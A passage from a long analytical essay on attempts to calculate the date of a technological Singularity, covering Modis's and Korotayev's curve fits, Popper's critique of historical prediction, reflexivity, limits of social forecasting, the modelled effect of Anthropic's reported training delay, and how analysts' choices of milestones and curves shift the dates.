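| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis's curve is exponential in the number of milestones, not in time. Complexity multiplies by about 2.1 at each milestone, so each interval between milestones is less than half as long as the one before. The intervals add up to a finite total, so the curve reaches infinity in about 2021. Modis pointed out that none of the five milestones forecast by the exponential had appeared, and took this as support for the logistic curve.

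This was a fair test. The exponential curve failed it, and the logistic curve did better but was still inaccurate. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis had suggested that the milestone of 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) now counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as that milestone, comparable in importance to the internet or the printing press. The year 2023 is ten years before the logistic date and 14 years after the exponential one.

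Modis then fitted the curve again, using only 14 milestones from the domestication of fire to AI. By this calculation, complexity is now at its maximum, and the next comparable milestone is due between 2050 and 2052. The two after that should come between 2085 and 2092 and between 2142 and 2163.

These dates depend heavily on the choice of curve. The fitted curve is symmetrical, so the predicted intervals between milestones are the past intervals in reverse order, each longer than the last. Modis has not observed a longer interval since the supposed peak, because the first interval after AI has not ended. Letting the forecaster decide what counts as a milestone is also risky. AI systems have improved so much since 2023 that someone else might already add another milestone, a quarter of a century earlier than predicted. Modis could answer that these improvements are part of the 2023 milestone,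 and the theory has no rule for deciding whether they are.

One of Modis's two reasons for expecting complexity to follow a bell-shaped curve comes from physics. A cup of coffee with cream is easy to describe at the start, when the cream sits on top, and at the end, when everything has mixed. It is most complex in between, while the cream swirls. Modis thinks human society is passing through a similar middle stage. But the result about coffee and cream applies to a closed system, and the Earth constantly receives energy from the Sun. Modis himself describes the world of his milestones as an open system. Even if complexity must fall eventually, the Sun has about five billion years of fuel left, so the physics gives no reason to place the peak in this century.

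Modis's other reason is that societies bring runaway trends under control, often without a conscious decision. His examples are fatal car accidents, AIDS and overpopulation. Population is the most relevant here. Modis fitted a logistic curve to it as well, and found that the yearly increase peaked about 25 years before complexity did. He notes that a newborn takes roughly that long to grow up and contribute something new, and suggests that slower population growth leads to slower innovation a generation later. He admits that this is not proof. A single pair of peaks could easily be a coincidence, especially when the position of one depends on the fitted curve. If the suggestion is right, though, the slowdown has a specific cause, and something other than births might end the slowdown.

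### The blow-up date as a turning point

Korotayev interprets his blow-up dates of 2027 and 2029 as signs of an inflection, the point where a curve begins to flatten. His main evidence is that population stopped following its hyperbola decades before those dates. He puts the inflection in population and world economic output in 1973, and thinks the general pace of development has since passed one too.

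Others who calculated such dates have taken a similar view. Korotayev reports that Sergey Grinchenko, who in 2001 calculated a date of 1981 from his own list, interpreted the years since 1981 as a period of deceleration. After Panov calculated his date of 2004, he turned to studying the slowdown of science and technology. David LePoire, who has also studied these lists, suggests possible causes of the slowdown, including more expensive energy, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the cost of protecting the environment. LePoire adds that only half of the discoveries have been made at the midpoint of a logistic curve, so on this view much change is still to come, but its pace will no longer increase.

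The argument explains why a formula can fit the past extremely well and still be wrong about the next decade. But it also makes the calculated date much less useful, because if the bend came in 1973, 2027 and 2029 have no particular significance. The lists also provide little evidence about whether the bend has happened. Modis's list has only one full interval that extends past 1973, the 45 years from the milestone of DNA and the transistor to that of the internet. The hyperbola gives 38 years for this interval. The longer actual interval is consistent with a slowdown, but earlier intervals differed from the formula by more.

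Korotayev seems to have become more open to a dramatic outcome. In *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2020), he repeated his doubts about an explosion of technology. In a 2025 article, however, he and two colleagues put the probability of human-level AI by 2027 to 2029 close to one. They expect it to begin an era of technological singularity and fundamentally change how humanity evolves. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since AI could transform human life even if milestones of all kinds became rarer. But anyone who cites Korotayev as an authority for the slowdown should mention the later article.

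### Could AI restart the acceleration?

The blogger Scott Alexander agrees that the acceleration ended but doubts that it ended for good. In an essay on the SSC Podcast (2019), he called the argument "very speculative" and credited most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

The argument begins with a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, and better ideas fed more people. According to Alexander, the world economy's doubling time shrank until about 1960 and then stopped shrinking.

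Growth continued but stopped accelerating because greater wealth no longer led to faster population growth. As families became richer, they chose to have fewer children. Population could not have kept up with a hyperbola anyway, because there is a limit to how fast people can have babies. Societies put their extra wealth into machines instead. A tractor does the work of many farmhands but cannot invent anything, so buying more tractors does not speed up invention as adding people did.

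AI could restore the link between wealth and the number of researchers. If a company can spend money on AI systems that do research, wealth again produces researchers, who help produce more wealth. These systems would not have to be much more intelligent than people, as long as their number grew along with the economy.

Suppose, as a simple case, that an economy doubles in 30 years with a fixed number of researchers. If the number of AI researchers then doubles whenever the economy does, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's calculation about computer chips. The series of doublings then ends after 60 years.

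This argument has the same weakness, because if each doubling requires twice as much research as the last, the extra researchers only keep growth steady. There is some evidence for this concern, since the share of people working in research has risen since 1960 and growth has not accelerated. Alexander concedes that discoveries may be getting harder to make, and expects a restored loop to run into some other bottleneck eventually.

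The disagreement with Modis and Yakovenko is therefore mostly about why growth slowed. If it slowed because people are scarce, as Modis's link between births and innovation implies, AI is a direct remedy. Yakovenko suggests that society cannot change much within a human lifetime, but that limit would not apply to machines either, since a copied program does not need 25 years to mature. Shortages of energy, or a shrinking supply of discoveries, would be harder for AI to overcome. Past population figures cannot show whether AI would restore growth, because people were the only researchers throughout the period they cover. AI systems can now do parts of a researcher's work, so economists should be able to measure how much the extra research adds to growth.

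However, Alexander's argument does not support the old dates. The constants that produced 2026 and 2029 come from a world in which an extra researcher took decades to raise and educate. A restored loop would have a new blow-up date, if it had one at all, which would depend on how much AI researchers cost to run and how much they discover. The timing of any restart would not make the 1960 calculation more or less accurate.

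## The view that the course of a society cannot be calculated

Modis and Yakovenko reject the older curves but calculate new dates from their own. Other critics think no curve can give such a date, however good the data and the formula, because a society's future depends on discoveries, choices and accidents that nobody can predict.

### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957) made the best-known case for this view in *The Poverty of Historicism*. "Historicism" was his name for the belief that history follows laws or rhythms from which social scientists can predict its course. He had Marxists in mind rather than people who fit curves to population figures, but his argument applies to both. It runs:

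1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore a theoretical science of history, comparable to theoretical physics, is impossible, and historicists are pursuing a mistaken aim.

Anyone who expects a Singularity accepts the first premise, since the event would result from new knowledge. Popper defended the second by pointing out that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A physicist who could have written down in 1900 the theory of gravity that Einstein published in 1915 would already have had the theory. Predicting a discovery in full therefore amounts to making it. Popper also argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its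 own future results, because it would complete the prediction only when the results arrived. He extended this argument to a society of scientists who share their findings.

Popper's argument is convincing about the content of discoveries, but a person can predict when a discovery will be made without describing it. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the sequence of human DNA by 2005. The researchers could not know the sequence in advance, but they finished in 2003, two years early. Popper's second premise would rule out a date only if it covered the timing of discoveries as well as their content. His logical argument does not establish that, and timing seems to be more predictable in some kinds of research than in others.

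The genome researchers knew roughly how to read DNA and that there were about three billion letters to read, so they could estimate how long the work would take by dividing that number by the speed they hoped to reach. Nobody has a similar count of the ideas still needed to build superhuman AI. A forecaster would have to know something about those ideas to count them, and Popper's argument does apply to that kind of knowledge. Yudkowsky similarly complained that people know almost nothing about how much computing power AI needs at each level of knowledge.

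The argument therefore affects some calculated dates more than others. Moravec's forecast of when a $1,000 computer would reach ten trillion operations per second assumed that chipmakers would keep finding improvements, but it required no theory of how minds work. The further step to human-level AI did depend on discoveries about how minds work. Korotayev's formulas don't depend on what is discovered, because they treat the pace of discovery as a quantity that follows its own law.

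Popper accepted predictions of what will happen in a society under stated conditions. He rejected predictions of historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge influences those developments. His argument is also compatible with giving a probability that something will happen by 2035. Vinge similarly thought nobody could foresee what would happen once superhuman minds were making the discoveries, but he still gave a range of years for the arrival of such minds.

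### Trends and laws

Popper complained that historicists treat trends as if they were laws. In his sense, a law describes what happens whenever certain conditions hold, and scientists can test it repeatedly, while a trend is a fact about what rose or fell in a particular place and period. He wrote that a trend can last for hundreds or even thousands of years and then change within a decade, giving population growth as his example. Three years after his book came out, Von Foerster and colleagues extended a population trend of almost two thousand years to infinity. The growth rate began to fall about ten years later.

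Popper also compared history to the life of a caterpillar. Someone who had watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, could not predict that it would turn into a butterfly. Human history is also a single case. Korotayev found that the population curve agrees with two milestone lists, but this does not add a second case, because all three are records of the same history.

Astronomers, however, can predict the future of the Sun, even though there is only one, because they have tested the relevant laws on other stars and in laboratories. A growth law for societies would need similar tests, and the economist Michael Kremer (1993) found one in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island near Tasmania. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions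 should have advanced further by the time Europeans began to reconnect them around 1500. Kremer found that the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. This order supports the idea behind the hyperbola. But we cannot calculate the exponent in the growth law from a ranking of five regions, and the exponent determines whether there is a blow-up date at all.

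Popper accepted that some trends can be explained. Such a trend continues only while certain conditions hold, so a forecaster should list the conditions and try to imagine how each could fail. Kurzweil did fairly well by this standard. He named a new chip technology and growing spending on computers as conditions, and critics can check both. Korotayev's mechanism, by contrast, covers only the human part of the milestone lists.

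### Forecasts that change what people do

People, unlike comets, respond to forecasts about themselves. This is known as reflexivity. Popper called it the Oedipus effect, after the king in Greek legend whose parents brought about a prophecy by trying to escape it. In his example, an analyst predicts that share prices will rise for three days and then fall. Shareholders sell on the third day to avoid the loss, so prices fall early and the prediction is wrong. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), describes the opposite case, in which a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail leads customers to withdraw their money, and the bank fails as a result.

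Reflexivity makes forecasting harder, but a public forecast can in principle allow for its own effect. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved this in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon proved it for elections in the same year. As an invented example, suppose that people slow AI development down more when forecasters publish a nearer date for superhuman AI, and that

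actual date = 2030 + ½ · (2040 − published date)

Publishing a forecast of 2030 delays the AI until 2035. Publishing 2035 causes a smaller delay, and the AI arrives in mid-2032. But a forecast of spring 2033 will be right, because the formula gives the same date. Such a date always exists if people's response changes without sudden jumps and the outcome stays within fixed limits.

To find that date, the forecaster has to know how people will respond to the forecast. A curve fitted to the past cannot show this, because few people in the past were responding to forecasts of a Singularity. *FuturICT* (2011), a proposal for a large European programme of social modelling, suggests that enough data on people's circumstances should make it possible to determine whether a prediction will defeat itself, fulfil itself or have no effect, but this is still only a hope for predictions of the Singularity.

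Reflexivity can also make a trend steadier. Gordon Moore of Intel observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. "Moore's law" then became a schedule that chipmakers and their suppliers planned around, because a company that fell behind would lose customers. Many of the dates based on computing power depend on this trend, which lasted so long partly because people were aiming for it. That is a reason to trust the trend for as long as chipmakers and their suppliers can afford to keep aiming for it.

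### Structural breaks and small events

A forecaster can try to allow for people's reactions, but it is harder to allow for a structural break, when the process behind the trend changes and the old curve no longer applies. Statisticians can test for a break only once they have enough observations from after it. When Umpleby checked the population formula in 1987, the total population still seemed to fit it, even though growth had been slowing for more than a decade.

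A Singularity in Good's sense would itself be a structural break, because machines would take over research that people used to do. AI research may already be going through such a change. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. It would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so the true change may be smaller. METR also guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, took this to mean in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. They had published forecasts from a detailed model less than three months earlier, and even the most aggressive of those had given a probability of less than 4 percent to a figure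 that high by November.

Small events can upset a forecast even when the process stays the same. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that tiny differences in the starting state of a simple weather model soon grew into completely different weather. This is known as the butterfly effect. *Predictive Analysis for Social Processes I* (2009) notes that market crashes, collapses of regimes and fads involve large parts of society, yet people rarely anticipate them. Better information might not help, because there may be fundamental limits to what anyone can predict about social systems.

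Historians cannot rerun history to see how much depends on chance, but Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) did something similar with pop music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to separate groups, whose members could also see how often others in their group had already downloaded each song. One song ranked 26th among the visitors who saw only names, but first in one group and 40th in another. A few early downloads, which were largely a matter of luck, attracted more.

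Nobody could have predicted that song's rank. But downloads were predictably more concentrated on a few hits in every group whose members could see earlier choices than among people who chose independently. Which company or technique will succeed in AI may be as hard to predict as which song will become a hit, but this does not show that the overall pace of progress is equally unpredictable.

### Tests of social prediction

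Salganik later organised one of the largest tests of how well researchers can predict individual lives, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). He and many colleagues used a study that had followed American children and their families from birth. By the time the child was nine, researchers had collected nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families. The organisers gave 160 teams this information, along with the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. For families whose results they had not seen, the teams had to predict six outcomes, including the child's school grades, whether the household had been evicted and whether the child's main carer had lost a job.

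Even with modern machine learning and an enormous amount of data, the best predictions accounted for only about 20 percent of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5 percent in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple formula that used four pieces of information. Some of the error may come from things that nobody recorded, such as a helpful neighbour, and some from events that had not yet happened when the child was nine.

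In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to determine whether forecasters fail because they lack data and good models or because the outcome depends on luck. If a perfect model still leaves a fraction F of the variation unexplained, the best possible R-squared is 1 − F. It would be 1 for a game of pure skill and 0 for roulette.

They tested this on the spread of messages on Twitter, where data are unusually plentiful. Their best model used information about the sender and the content, including how well identical content had done before, but explained less than half of the variation in how far messages spread. They then simulated messages spreading through an artificial network. A forecaster with perfect knowledge of a uniform system could do much better than any real model had, but a small error in judging a message's appeal,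 or slight differences in appeal between messages, greatly reduced the achievable accuracy. They concluded that the realistic limit on accuracy is probably close to what they had achieved on Twitter, and lower still for social systems with less data.

Colbaugh, Glass and Johnson (2013) are more hopeful in *Predictive Non-equilibrium Social Science*. In their case study, they attributed the failure of standard methods partly to the mistaken assumption that a model that explains events well will also predict them, and partly to studying the wrong features of social life. These mistakes may explain many failures, but the simulations are a reason to doubt that they explain all of them, since small errors in the inputs made the predictions worse even when the researchers knew exactly how the system worked.

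Martin and colleagues distinguish their own predictions, made before anyone had passed a message on, from those of researchers who "peek" by watching a message spread for a while and then predicting the rest. Peeking usually works much better, and extrapolation is a form of it. Kurzweil observed a century of growth in computing power and continued the curve, rather than deducing the growth from conditions in 1900. The limits that Martin and colleagues found are therefore too strict for extrapolated trends. However, peeking helps only with a process that has already begun, and no machine was doing research when Kurzweil made his forecasts.

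In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied forecasts based on judgement. He asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to give probabilities for future events, and collected tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades. A typical question had three possible answers: more of something, less of it, or no change. The experts did barely better than chance.

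Tetlock also found that simple rules that extended recent trends did better than the experts. His results, which critics often cite as evidence against calculating the future, therefore count more against dates based on judgement, such as Vinge's and Yudkowsky's, than against dates based on curves. They give the curves only modest support, however, because most of the questions concerned the next few years. Assuming that a government's debt will keep growing at its recent rate is much safer than extending a hyperbola to infinity.

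Tetlock and colleagues (2023) examined longer periods in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists had estimated which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists did better on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster over time. So 25-year forecasts can be informative, at least about things that change slowly and that specialists understand.

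Skill in political forecasting does not necessarily carry over to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated that progress the most, along with the general public.

### Single cases and totals

Totals can be much easier to predict than single cases, such as one family or one message. Suppose that each of a million families has a 5 percent chance of eviction in a given year, independently of the others. Nobody can tell which families will lose their homes, but the total will very probably be within 1 percent of 50,000. Twitter data show the same effect. An earlier model that Martin and colleagues describe explained only about a third of the variation between single messages, but on average its predictions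 matched the actual sizes almost perfectly, with an R-squared of about 0.98.

Sornette (2008), in *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems*, defends social prediction on similar grounds. Sornette, who had calculated a date of about 2052 with Johansen, objects to the claim that complex systems are unpredictable by nature. His main example is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that changes in steps by a simple rule. One such rule can carry out any computation, and in general the only way to find out what its cells will do is to run it. But when the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks and kept only the most important details, the blocks followed a simpler rule, and their behavior could be predicted. In the same way, Sornette argues, engineers can predict the flow of water without following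 each molecule.

He also thinks that people can sometimes predict sudden transitions. In his view, a stock market crash comes from a special process in which investors reinforce each other's behaviour, so it is not just a larger version of an ordinary bad day. That process may leave signs beforehand. This is relevant to dating the Singularity, which is also supposed to be a sudden transition.

The example of the automaton shows that a system's outline can be predictable even when its details are not. It does not show that every system has a predictable outline, or that a hyperbola is the right one for human history. Johansen and Sornette's fits to world population gave dates from 2052 to 2079, depending on the formula, so they had not found an outline that fixed the date closely.

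Some social trends have nevertheless lasted for decades. *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (2010) gives Moore's law as a famous example of a successful forecast, and describes social prediction as limited but more powerful than people usually believe. *FuturICT* mentions both Moore's law and population growth, but restricts long-term forecasts to a few such global trends and warns that exact timing is generally difficult to predict. Population is steady over short periods because most of the people who will be alive in ten years are alive now.

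Totals stay steady only while individual variations are mostly independent. A recession threatens many families at once, so their misfortunes add up instead of cancelling out. The population slowdown was similar, since people in many countries began having smaller families within a few decades of each other.

A Singularity date is the date when something first happens, not a total or an average, and how predictable it is depends on what has to happen. If it is the day when computing reaches a certain price, it depends on a total, the combined efforts of a whole industry. If the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every two years, a 10 percent error in the price moves the date by only about three months.

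Good's date can't be calculated as an average over companies, because the first ultraintelligent machine would come from one project. But competition makes the date steadier, because if several companies are a few months behind the leader, the leader's failure would delay the machine by only a few months. The date could move by years if something affected all the companies together, such as a war, a treaty or a needed idea that none of them could find.

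The steadiness of totals helps less in calculating blow-up dates. Von Foerster and colleagues used world population, a total that was steady and quite well measured by 1960. But population had to fall below their curve at some time before the blow-up date, and they could not work out when from the steadiness of earlier growth.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

A decision in November 2026 allows a rough estimate of how far one company can move the date of a Singularity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of the model, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. Amodei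 said the delay would continue if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

Expectations about AI helped bring about this decision, which makes it a case of reflexivity. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had cited the drastic speed of recent progress as a reason to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because people's actions can change the risk.

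The AI Futures Project openly wants its forecasts to have this effect. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and used this to argue for a pause. In the demographers' terms, they made a projection and hope its condition will not hold. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group had proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. This is the reverse of a target date, since the group hopes superintelligence will not arrive sooner.

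In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that, according to the group's model, Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research, so most of the work that leads to better AI models could continue. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect of the delay.

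The group estimated larger effects for measures that slow the research itself. One is a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for the industry. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a 15 percent cap on computing power for research that makes AI more capable.

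| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for new models | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for new models | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for new models | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for new models | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
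| 15 percent cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

A waiting period applies to each new AI model, so the delays add up. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that neither wait causes a longer delay because researchers can keep using the best AI model already in service, which is only slightly behind the new one.

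If these estimates are roughly right, one company decision on this scale makes no practical difference to a forecast such as 2029 or 2045. It would matter only to a forecast that names the day, such as the one for July 2034, which a delay of two or three days would move from a Tuesday to a Thursday or Friday. New evidence changes forecasts much more. In August, the most aggressive forecaster in the group had given even odds that AI would fully automate AI research before 2029. After METR's estimate, the whole group expected this in 2027.

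The estimate of 2 to 3 days covers only the change to Anthropic's training schedule, not how other people might react. Competitors might follow Anthropic's example or use the time to catch up. Amodei announced the delay together with proposals for legislation, and lawmakers may find a slowdown easier to support once a leading company has tried one. If the delay contributed even slightly to a law that slowed the whole industry by a year, that contribution could matter more than the delay's direct effect.

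It is also uncertain how much Anthropic has slowed down. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety work, which would slow progress more than postponing the run alone.

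Some forecasters have tried to estimate the combined effect of such decisions. A panel from the forecasting organisation Swift Centre gave a 19 percent chance that deliberate slowing would delay by a year or more the arrival of AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Oscar, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, added the panel's estimates to the AI Futures Project's forecast, which made the median date 7 to 9 months later. This calculation assumes that people are equally likely to slow AI down whether they expect it soon or much later. Reflexivity is a reason to doubt that, because people who expect such AI next year have a much stronger motive to delay it than people who expect it in 2045.

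## How far the date depends on the analyst's choices

The analyst's choice of events, period and curve can move a Singularity date by centuries. People have calculated dates as early as 2004 and as late as AD 3930 from lists of turning points alone. By comparison, one company's decision may move the date by days, and a strong public reaction might move it by years.

### Dates from lists of turning points

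The table compares dates from Panov and Korotayev with those in three other works: *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2024), *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, 2022), and *Global Society as Singularity and Point of Transition to the New Phase* (Dobrolyubov).

| Events | Calculation | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Panov's list, all of life | Panov's formula | 2004 |
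| Panov's list, human history only | Panov's formula | 2064 |
| Panov's list | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Panov's list | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 |
| Modis's list | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis's list | Bellina and colleagues | 2058 |
| Phases of technology, past 40,000 years | Grinin and colleagues | early 22nd century |
| Growth in the size of societies | Dobrolyubov | 3930 |

The gap between 2004 and 2064 comes from the choice of period. According to Korotayev, Panov's formula gives the later date when the list starts with the Middle Palaeolithic, the age of the Neanderthals, instead of the origin of life. Either starting point is reasonable, because the whole history of life provides more data, but human history might follow its own law.

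Korotayev used Panov's whole list of revolutions but changed the calculation. Panov's formula relates the date of each revolution to its number in the sequence, while Korotayev's relates the rate of revolutions to the time remaining before the Singularity. That change alone moved the date from 2004 to 2027.

Bellina and colleagues used the same hyperbola as Korotayev but made it pass exactly through the last rate in each list. In Modis's list, that rate comes from the 45 years between the DNA-and-transistor milestone and the internet milestone. If the interval had been 40 years, their date would have been about ten years earlier. Modis also counted his dates back from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues counted them back from 2020 and so put the internet in 2015. Correcting this changes their date from 2058 to 2038.

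Grinin and colleagues included only changes in technology. They divide the past 40,000 years into four systems of production, beginning with hunting and gathering, and each system into six phases. They treat everything from 1950 to the 2060s or 2070s as a single Cybernetic Revolution, whereas Panov has separate revolutions in 1950 and 1991. Longer phases imply slower change, which helps to explain why their date is so much later. Korotayev, one of the three authors, has now published dates of 2027, 2029 and the early 22nd century, each with an R-squared of at least 0.99.

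Dobrolyubov objects that milestone lists treat very different events, such as the beginning of farming and the invention of the internet, as equally important. He looks instead at when people first formed a united society of each size, from the settlements of about 10,000 BC to the nation he sees in Roman Italy in 27 BC. He fits a straight line to six such steps, which gives one step every 1,893 years. The line puts the eighth step, a single global society, in 3930.

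A straight line never reaches infinity, so 3930 is the year his line crosses a threshold, and the event it marks does not require smarter machines. The line is also a rough fit, missing his six dates by about 170 to 680 years. His last four intervals shrink from 3,000 years to 2,000, 1,500 and 1,473, so someone looking for acceleration could also find it in his data.

Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, wrote in *The Socio-technological Singularity* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 1997) that, depending on the variable and data range chosen, a trend could reach infinity at one date, "or another, or none at all". In one of his examples, a chart of about a dozen inventions, the delay between discovery and practical use shrank to zero in 2000. World population gave him 2035. He thought it pointless to argue over 2029 or 2035, but he took the fact that several trends pointed to the first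 half of the 21st century as a sign that a fundamental change was likely.

### How one recent date can decide the result

Suppose a historian names three turning points, in 1800, 1900 and 1940. The intervals are 100 and 40 years, so the second is 0.4 times as long as the first. If the intervals keep shrinking by that ratio, the next ones last 16 years, 6.4 years, 2.56 years and so on. These later intervals add up to just under 27 years, which puts the Singularity in 1967.

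Another historian agrees about everything except the last turning point, which she dates to 1950. Now the intervals are 100 and 50 years, and the ones that follow add up to another 50, so the Singularity comes in 2000. In general, if the two intervals are a and b, the time left after the last turning point is

b²/(a − b)

The divisor is the difference between the intervals. As they become more alike it approaches zero, and the date moves rapidly into the future.

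| Date of the last turning point | Calculated Singularity |
|---|---|
| 1940 | 1967 |
| 1950 | 2000 |
| 1960 | 2050 |
| 1970 | 2133 |
| 1980 | 2300 |
| 2000 | never |

Older turning points affect the calculated date less. Moving the first from 1800 to 1790, and leaving the others at 1900 and 1940, changes the result only from 1967 to 1963.

Historians could easily disagree by ten years about when a real turning point happened. Modis's milestone for 1950 combines the Second World War, nuclear energy, the transistor, the structure of DNA and Sputnik, which span 1939 to 1957. In his 2025 study, Modis dated each milestone by averaging the dates of a cluster of events. One cluster, with an average date of 1896, includes the First World War, which began 18 years later.

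A list of 20 or 27 milestones is less sensitive to a single date than a list of three, but most of those milestones are too old to have much effect on the date when the curve reaches infinity. Modis moved the domestication of fire from 325,000 years ago in his earlier list to 700,000 in the later one, and a change of that size has almost no effect on whether that date is 2029 or 2129. He acknowledges that his forecasts depend heavily on the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance onward.

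### What an R-squared of 0.999 proves

Korotayev's formulas account for 99.9 percent of the variation in the rate of milestones. This close fit is much weaker evidence for his dates than it seems, because he calculated both quantities he compared from the same list of dates.

The rate is one divided by the interval from a milestone to the next. That interval is always part of the time remaining, which runs from the same milestone to the blow-up date. After the origin of life, for example, about 4 billion years remained, and the next milestone came 2 billion years later. If every interval takes up a sizeable share of the time remaining, the rate must be roughly proportional to one divided by the time remaining, which is a hyperbola with an exponent near 1. Any list with this kind of spacing would produce that exponent, which impressed Korotayev even more than the agreement between the dates.

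The range of the data then raises the R-squared. In Modis's list, the time remaining falls from 10 billion years to about 80 years. Korotayev fitted the curve on logarithmic scales, where a formula that is wrong by a factor of two at every point can still account for nearly all the variation in such data. His formula is typically wrong by about 20 percent. Even dates scattered at random along a logarithmic scale of time would typically give an R-squared of roughly 0.96.

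Changing the blow-up date also hardly changes the R-squared. The table shows the result of repeating Korotayev's fit to Modis's list with that date fixed in advance.

| Blow-up date | R-squared |
|---|---|
| 2029 | 0.999 |
| 2100 | 0.998 |
| 2200 | 0.997 |

This is because 71 years is negligible compared with the age of a milestone millions of years old. Moving the date from 2029 to 2100 changes the time remaining by more than the formula's typical error of 20 percent for only the last three rates in the list. So the billions of years before the Industrial Revolution provide almost no evidence about which century the date falls in.

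The fit shows that the milestones are more evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale than random dates would be. History may have been that regular, but people who compile such lists also tend to space out their choices, since they have little reason to name two revolutions close together and leave a long period empty.

The way Modis grouped events in his 2025 study may have added to the regularity. He sorted 128 events into periods that get longer in proportion to their distance from the present, then took the peaks as his milestones. Because periods in the distant past are long, only a few peaks can occur there. The method would therefore tend to produce milestones that crowd towards the present even if the events had been evenly spread.

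### Why recent events crowd the lists

People remember more events from the recent past than from the distant past and find it hard to judge which recent events will matter. A list of important events could therefore seem to accelerate towards the year someone compiled it, even if the pace of change had been constant.

Modis raised this possibility himself, in a book chapter that he says he published despite the editor's vehement objections. A woman had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now will know what Facebook or even the internet was.

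Modis has since answered that a handful of the greatest milestones would keep their importance, and that the ones since the Renaissance are too recent for people to have forgotten any. This deals with forgetting better than with exaggeration, because we may still overrate the internet by putting it in the same class as the Renaissance. He adds that people recognised the importance of the internet and AI at once, but this is weak support because people also greet many things as revolutionary that turn out not to be.

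Dobrolyubov mentions a joke by Korotayev, who applied the hyperbola to the events of antiquity and found a "Korotayev-Archimedes singularity" in AD 115. The Roman Empire was then near its greatest extent, and no runaway growth followed. Dobrolyubov thinks that if Western civilisation collapsed as Rome did, later historians would consider its recent revolutions less important and draw a flatter curve.

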